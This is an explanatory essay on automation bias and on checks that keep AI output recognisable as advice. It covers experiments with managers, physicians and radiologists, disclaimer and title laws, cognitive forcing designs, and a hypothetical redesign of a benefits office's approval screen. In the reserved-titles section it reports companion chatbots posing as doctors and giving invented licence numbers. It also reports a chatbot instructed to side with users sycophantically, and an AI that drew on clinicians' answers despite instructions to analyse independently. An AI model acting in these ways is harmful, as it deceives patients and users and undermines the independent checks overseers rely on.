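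The managers had 20 minutes to review job descriptions or budget documents. The researchers told one randomly assigned group that the drafts came from an AI tool the managers had used. They told a second group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the managers and appeared on their department's chart, and a third that the drafts came from a human employee called Alex. All three groups reviewed the same documents.

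Wiles and colleagues scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of errors the manager found) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that were correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A manager who finds four of ten errors and raises one false alarm has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.53.

The "AI employee" label had no significant average effect on the score, on requests for further review or on how much responsibility managers took for the documents. But it seemed to affect managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts.

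| | No AI on chart: "AI tool" | No AI on chart: "AI employee" | AI on chart: "AI tool" | AI on chart: "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 45% | 42% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 62% | 62% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 12% | 14% | 19% | 27% |

In organisations with AI on the org chart, the label reduced the score by about 16 percent and increased requests for further review by about 44 percent. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that, according to one manager, people responded to an error by the firm's AI agent by asking why "Kevin" had made a mistake. The agent cannot lose a job or a bonus, so responsibility that shifts to it no longer gives anyone a reason to check.

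Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another reviewer were "kicking it down the road", but they may have asked because they knew they had checked badly. Nearly everyone asked for further review when it was free, so the researchers also tested a version in which managers who asked won tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. In organisations with AI on the chart, the "AI employee" label made managers choose correctly about 17 percentage points more often. This doesn't establish that they knew how well they had checked. They were also asking more often and catching fewer errors, which would have made their choices correct more often even if they had no idea how well they had done.

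### How far to trust the subgroup result

Some reports presented the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18 percent drop in errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also describes a general effect. The full results are inconsistent with a general effect that large. The average change in the score was −0.003 (standard error 0.019), so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, and even the lower end is a fall of about 8 percent.

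The subgroup is small. Only 713 managers submitted scorable reviews. If 23 percent of them came from organisations with AI on the chart, the subgroup has about 164 people, or about 55 for each label.

The evidence is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of organisation, a difference as large as the one in requests for further review would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The figure is about 3 percent for the review score and 6 to 8 percent for the two measures of responsibility, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. Testing several outcomes also makes a chance finding more likely. With five independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but they do not state that they registered the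 comparison between organisations with and without AI on the chart.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the organisations had chosen whether to put AI on a chart. Those that did were larger, and the managers from them were less senior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, the technology industry or daily AI use explained the pattern and found that none did, but they did not report checking seniority in the same way.

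The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with only managers from such organisations. It is weak evidence that adding an AI agent to a chart makes managers careless, because nobody has randomly added agents to some charts and not others.

A less publicised result does not depend on the subgroup. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's work found only 41 percent of the errors, even though they knew their task was to review the documents.

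### Physicians with good and bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

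Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group received flawed advice on only half of the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

The trial did not include physicians working without ChatGPT, so the difference in scores combines two effects. Physicians in the flawed group may have followed wrong advice, but they also lacked the correct advice that the other group received. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation could still have scored lower than one who received the right answer. The trial is strong evidence that the quality of AI advice affects trained physicians' performance, but it does not show how much of the difference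 was due to automation bias.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each physician's answer before and after the advice. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own.

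The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted CORA's answer 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 65 percent of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. If they had accepted CORA's answers blindly, they would have kept almost none of their right answers in the latter cases.

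The physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Looking up sources is still a sensible check, and it usually helped, because CORA was right more often when its citations supported its answer. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

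### Equal applicants and easy puzzles

Checking is harder when no single recommendation looks wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose among job applicants of different races using simulated AI recommendations. Without the recommendations, participants chose equally qualified applicants from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's applicants up to 90 percent of the time, as *BiasLab* (2026) also reports.

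A participant could follow any one of those recommendations without choosing a worse applicant. The mistake appears only across many choices, so someone deciding one case at a time may never see it, and reading each résumé more carefully might not help. An employer would have to compare selection rates across hundreds of decisions to find it.

People also accept wrong answers that they could check for themselves. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly.

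Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants who had one did about 25 percentage points better when it was right and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" because people adopted the chatbot's answer without working through the puzzle. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

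This experiment included the comparison that the trial in Pakistan lacked, so it shows that wrong advice did harm and was not merely unhelpful. Even so, relying on the chatbot could be a reasonable policy. If it is right with probability *r*, the average change in accuracy is

25r − 15(1 − r) = 40r − 15,

which is positive whenever *r* is above 37.5 percent. Most people who use a good chatbot for such puzzles would gain by it. They would still be unable to tell which of its answers were wrong.

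### When people trust AI too little

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In their later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to override a system may therefore make people more comfortable using it, even if they rarely change its answers.

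Algorithm aversion and automation bias can both be real, and which one appears may depend on whether people see the system's errors. Dietvorst's participants saw how each forecast turned out, and people who see errors may reject a system that is still better than they are. A clerk who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and may stop looking for errors after seeing none.

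Physicians have underused AI too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading model, along with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, physicians with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it missed most of that advantage.

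Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to make the results worse when the AI was better.

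A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong. The weaker partner in a team is less able to judge when to overrule the stronger one, so if that partner is a person with the final say, they will overrule the AI on some answers it got right.

The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested systems older than today's chatbots, but newer results follow the same pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

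The dermatology experiment supports the same conclusion. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, while physicians with its help reached 82.6 percent. When a physician's first answer differed from CORA's and one of the two was right, CORA's was right 78 percent of the time. Physicians would have been right more often if they had copied every CORA answer, even counting the cases in which its advice was harmful.

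An essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 argues, according to Medical Economics, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so physicians who oversee such systems might make care worse. This is plausible for questions with a known answer, such as those in most of these experiments, but less certain in a clinic, where a physician may also have to find out facts that nobody has written down.

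### Planted errors and ordinary work

An experiment with planted errors can show that a label or advice caused a change in people's behavior, because the researchers know the right answers and assign the conditions at random. The error rates in such an experiment are a much poorer guide to what happens at work, mainly because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

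*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used a real system and its natural errors. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3 percent). In 12 of those, or 0.2 percent of all readings, pathologists did harm by adopting the AI's wrong answer.

A simple calculation shows how much the error rate matters:

accuracy lost to wrong advice = share of advice that is wrong × fall in accuracy when it is wrong.

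The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Because 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, they made 18 fewer correct ratings per 100. If only 2.3 percent had been wrong and they had responded to each error in the same way, they would have made about 1.4 fewer. But people who see an error once a month may be less alert than those who see one every few minutes, so their response may differ.

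Experiments can also make people look more careful than they are at work. The managers in the organisation-chart experiment knew they were supposed to review the documents and had to concentrate for only 20 minutes, unlike a manager who has spent two years approving ALEX-3's budgets without finding a serious mistake. But low stakes may have made participants less careful than they would be at work. No real budget depended on the managers' review, and the doctors in the trials had no patient to examine and did not risk a lawsuit. Because these differences affect the results in opposite directions, researchers cannot simply correct them up or down.

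*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more common. It seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate, but the sample was too small to test this formally.

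Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. The writer of such a case has already chosen the relevant facts. In a real consultation, a doctor who accepts an early suggestion may stop asking questions and never hear about a symptom that contradicts it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians.

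The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County followed more than half of the wrong flags but rejected the rest, which suggests that the mixed results of these experiments extend beyond the laboratory.

An organisation could measure how well its staff check documents by planting a few known errors in their ordinary work and correcting any they miss before the work goes out. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A firm that planted one error a month for each of 100 managers would have 1,200 tests a year, and the errors would be rare enough that managers could not expect one in every document.

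## Which markers keep advice recognisable as advice, and do they work?

A marker is a visible sign or procedure, such as a signature, label or log, that shows whether an output is advice or a decision. An engineer's seal is a strong marker because it names a person who can lose a licence. Most AI outputs carry a much weaker marker, such as small print warning that the system can make mistakes. Between these extremes, legislatures have reserved professional titles for people and required people to make certain decisions. Some organisations have also changed how their staff review recommendations.

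### Labels and disclaimers

A medical disclaimer tells the reader that no licensed professional vouches for the answer. Adding one takes the provider almost no effort, yet AI models have largely stopped giving them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent among 2022 models to 0.97 percent among 2025 models.

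The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about the safety of medicines. The researchers counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am an AI", so advice to see a doctor did not count. They also used the developer interface, which leaves out any notice a website displays around the chat.

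Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers to medical image questions that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27 percent of mammograms and 69 percent of chest X-rays, and the simple average of the disclaimer rates for the four 2025 models is about 10 percent.

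One recommendation is to include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including it every time, because if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the same warning on all 1,000 doesn't help the reader find the 50.

Warnings may also do little even when people see them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

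The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The estimated drop in people's belief that they were right was 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals extending to about 0.2, so the effect on judgment, though small, could be as large as the effect on trust.

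The evidence on medical disclaimers is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes, and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The answers with and without disclaimers also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey cannot isolate the disclaimers' effect.

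A disclaimer can still affect who pays for a mistake, as it did in *Hedley Byrne*. A badly chosen label may do harm, as "AI employee" seems to have done among managers whose employers already had AI on their organisation charts.

### Reserved titles

Patients who see the title "doctor" on a clinic door can infer that a licensing board has licensed this person and can revoke the licence. California already prohibited people from falsely implying that they held a health care licence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill applies the same rules to companies that develop or deploy AI, whether the misleading words appear in the system's advertising or in its "functionality". The bill therefore covers a chatbot's own replies.

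The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) on October 11, 2025, and the Medical Board of California (2025) listed no opponents of the bill. According to AGORA's *California AB 489*, licensing boards can ask a court to stop improper use of a term, and each improper use is a separate violation. A chatbot that calls itself a doctor in 10,000 conversations could therefore commit 10,000 violations.

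Pennsylvania has relied on an older law, its Medical Practice Act. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, the state medical board asks a court to stop Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, from practising medicine unlawfully. Under the Act, the board does not have to show that anybody was injured.

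*Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that a false licence number is a key part of the state's case. About a month after the lawsuit, White's news organisation, Spotlight PA, tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked for one. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

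Some of these cases are more misleading than others. A character on Replika first declined to give medical advice, and supplied a licence number only after the reporter had told it that it was a doctor. A user who gives that instruction knows they made the doctor up, but someone who finds "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on the site Talkie with more than 37,000 listed "connectors", may not realise the doctor is invented. In either case, the invented number is worse than the title, because strangers use licence numbers to check a professional's standing.

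Title laws protect the meaning of the word "doctor", but they don't help a patient judge an answer that comes without a title. A chatbot can give the same diagnosis as a doctor without claiming a licence. Laws against practising without a licence could still apply to the chatbot, since they cover the service as well as the title. In November 2026, Rohit Chopra, head of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said of licensing rules, "There is no AI exception", according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*. The agency was considering lawsuits but had not named a company.

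### Laws that require a person to decide

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further than a title law. It bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The software must also base its result on information about the individual patient, not solely on group data.

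Other states have passed similar laws. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent medical judgment. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials, even in part, and lets the insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of them at any time.

A doctor's name on a denial letter implies that a qualified person considered the case, but a doctor can sign without doing so. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was a simple way to match routine claims with their billing codes. California law already allowed only clinicians to deny claims on grounds of medical necessity, so a rule about who signs was not enough to guarantee a review.

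Compliance depends on what regulators inspect. SB 1120 opens the software to state audits and requires insurers to describe in their written policies how they use and oversee it. But a policy can describe a careful review that never happens, and a file containing a recommendation, a name and a date looks the same whether the doctor spent 20 minutes reading or one second. To tell the difference, an inspector needs records of which documents the doctor opened and what the doctor thought before seeing the software's answer.

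### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Asking reviewers to record their own judgment first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can simply accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

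Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds for them or click a button to request them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
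| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people without any AI. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

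Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, looked more closely at whether people judge better before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. In one of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the witnesses. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the assessment first.

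The first group then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their own answers. Only 43 percent of their final answers were right, which was not significantly better than the 34 percent in the group that saw the AI first. Their initial answers had been more accurate, so an office that kept only the final ones would have lost that accuracy. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 10 adopted the AI's verdict outright and another 32 settled on "medium".

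Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion can also delay useful help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who decided first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the group that saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI did at least as well alone, so there was little to gain from shielding clinicians from it.

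In the same trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers saw signs that the AI drew on those answers in its analysis, although it had instructions to analyse the case independently first. Software meant to give a second opinion should not receive the clinician's answer until it has finished its own analysis.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians' fatigue with alerts. Recording a first judgment is therefore justified more by the evidence it leaves in the file than by its effect on the result.

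### Explanations and reasons

Organisations often add an explanation so that the reviewer can check a recommendation. Whether this helps seems to depend on how hard the explanation is to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern, with participants who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced this further.

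In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were initially wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 77 percent of the time when they thought a citation supported it, and 34 percent of the time when they did not. A citation gives readers a way to check an answer, but checking a medical citation takes time, and a hurried reader may treat the citation as a sign of authority even when the answer is wrong.

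Organisations can ask reviewers for explanations too, but many require one only for rejecting a recommendation, which makes rejecting more work than agreeing. Requiring a reason of similar length for agreement would remove that difference. Reviewers might respond with boilerplate, such as "criteria not met" on 900 consecutive files. This is harder to do without reading anything if they have to name the document that settled the case and a fact that would have changed the result.

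### Logs, planted errors and appeals

A log lets auditors compare the recommendation with the reviewer's decision. It can also frighten staff into agreeing with the recommendation, as Poland's recording of changes may have done. Managers should therefore log agreements in the same way as overrides, and not punish staff for how often they override.

Planted errors test reviewers more directly, but they measure an office's performance better than one employee's. Suppose a reviewer receives one planted error a month and catches six of the twelve in a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reviewer's true detection rate runs from about 21 to 79 percent, which is a poor basis for disciplining anyone. The office also has to vary the errors, or staff will learn to spot the planted ones and miss the real ones.

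Appeals let the affected person challenge a decision that the first reviewer got wrong. The person hearing the appeal needs the power to make a new decision, and should read the case before seeing the original recommendation. Otherwise the appeal may repeat the first review.

An office cannot treat a lack of appeals as proof that its decisions are sound, because most people never appeal. The health policy organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients appealed less than 12 percent of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of advance approval. Insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed denials. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases, so the share of all denials that were wrong may have been lower.

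### When oversight protects the system

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Green examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some relied on officials' discretion to overrule it, and the most demanding required "meaningful" human involvement.

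Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

The second objection is that the reviewer's presence makes a bad system easier to defend. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described the output as a mere "second opinion" when critics raised concerns. Green finds a similar problem in *Loomis*. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support sentences judges would have given anyway.

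The reviewer may also take the blame for an outcome they had little control over. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can protect the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the investigators, the police chief called it sloppy work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more carefully. The detective deserves some of the blame for that, but had not chosen the system.

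The best reply to Green is that oversight can work when reviewers have time, information the system lacks and the power to refuse. Allegheny County's hotline workers, who could read the original records, caught many of the tool's errors. Green acknowledges this result and thinks better procedures may help, including having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

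The reply works for mistakes in individual cases but does not answer Green's point about systems whose rules are unjust. A Polish clerk with unlimited time to check a woman's score would have found the total correct, including the extra point for her sex, and only someone with the power to change the scoring could have removed that point.

Green therefore proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let it decide most cases, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Asking for evidence before launch is sensible, but that evidence can go out of date as staff get used to the system, so the agency would have to keep testing.

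### Redesigning a benefits office's approval screen

In a hypothetical office that pays housing support to people with a monthly income below $1,800, software reads payroll records and recommends whether to grant each application. The screen opens with "Recommendation: refuse" and a large button marked "Confirm". To grant the application instead, an officer has to open a second page and type a reason. The file then records the result, the officer's number and the time.

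One applicant normally earns $1,500 a month but received an extra $600 in back pay in March. The office's rules exclude back pay from income, but the software counts it, calculates an income of $2,100 and recommends refusal. Under the old design, a busy officer confirms the recommendation, and nobody reading the file later can tell whether the officer looked at the payslip.

The new screen opens with the application and supporting documents. The officer enters a provisional decision and names the evidence for it, and the software locks this entry before showing its recommendation. It then displays the income figure it used, where that figure came from and any missing records. "Grant", "refuse" and "ask for more information" are equally easy to select, and each requires a short reason.

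| | Old file | New file |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's first view | None | Grant, locked at 10:42 |
| Documents opened | No record | Application and March payslip |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Refuse, based on income of $2,100; software version recorded |
| Final decision | Refused at 10:31 | Granted at 10:46 |
| Reason | Blank | Payslip includes $600 of back pay, which the rules exclude |
| Appeal | General address | A different officer, who reads the case before seeing either result |

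An outsider can now see that a person found a fact the software had misread and acted on it. Agreement is harder to interpret, because an officer in a hurry could enter "refuse" as the first view in every case and then accept whatever the software recommended. To detect this, an auditor could give 50 of the files to another officer without the earlier results and compare the two sets of first views. Planting errors, such as a wrong income figure, would show whether officers still notice them after seeing the recommendation.

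The new procedure takes time. Suppose the office receives 1,300 applications a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes. An officer with six and a half hours a day for reviews can handle 130 a week, so the office needs ten officers. If it has only four, each case gets six minutes, and the new screen will record inadequate reviews in more detail.

The office could instead let the software grant applications by itself and assign its officers to the cases where a mistake would hurt the applicant most. If the software recommends refusal in 400 cases, four officers have time to review all of those and a random 120 of the 900 recommended grants. Mixing the two groups only partly hides the recommendation from officers, because 77 percent of the cases they see will be recommended refusals. The office would also have to accept some wrong grants and decide not to pursue applicants for its own errors.

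That leaves 780 grants a week that no officer has read. Their files should describe them as automated decisions and name the manager responsible for the system, not a reviewing officer.
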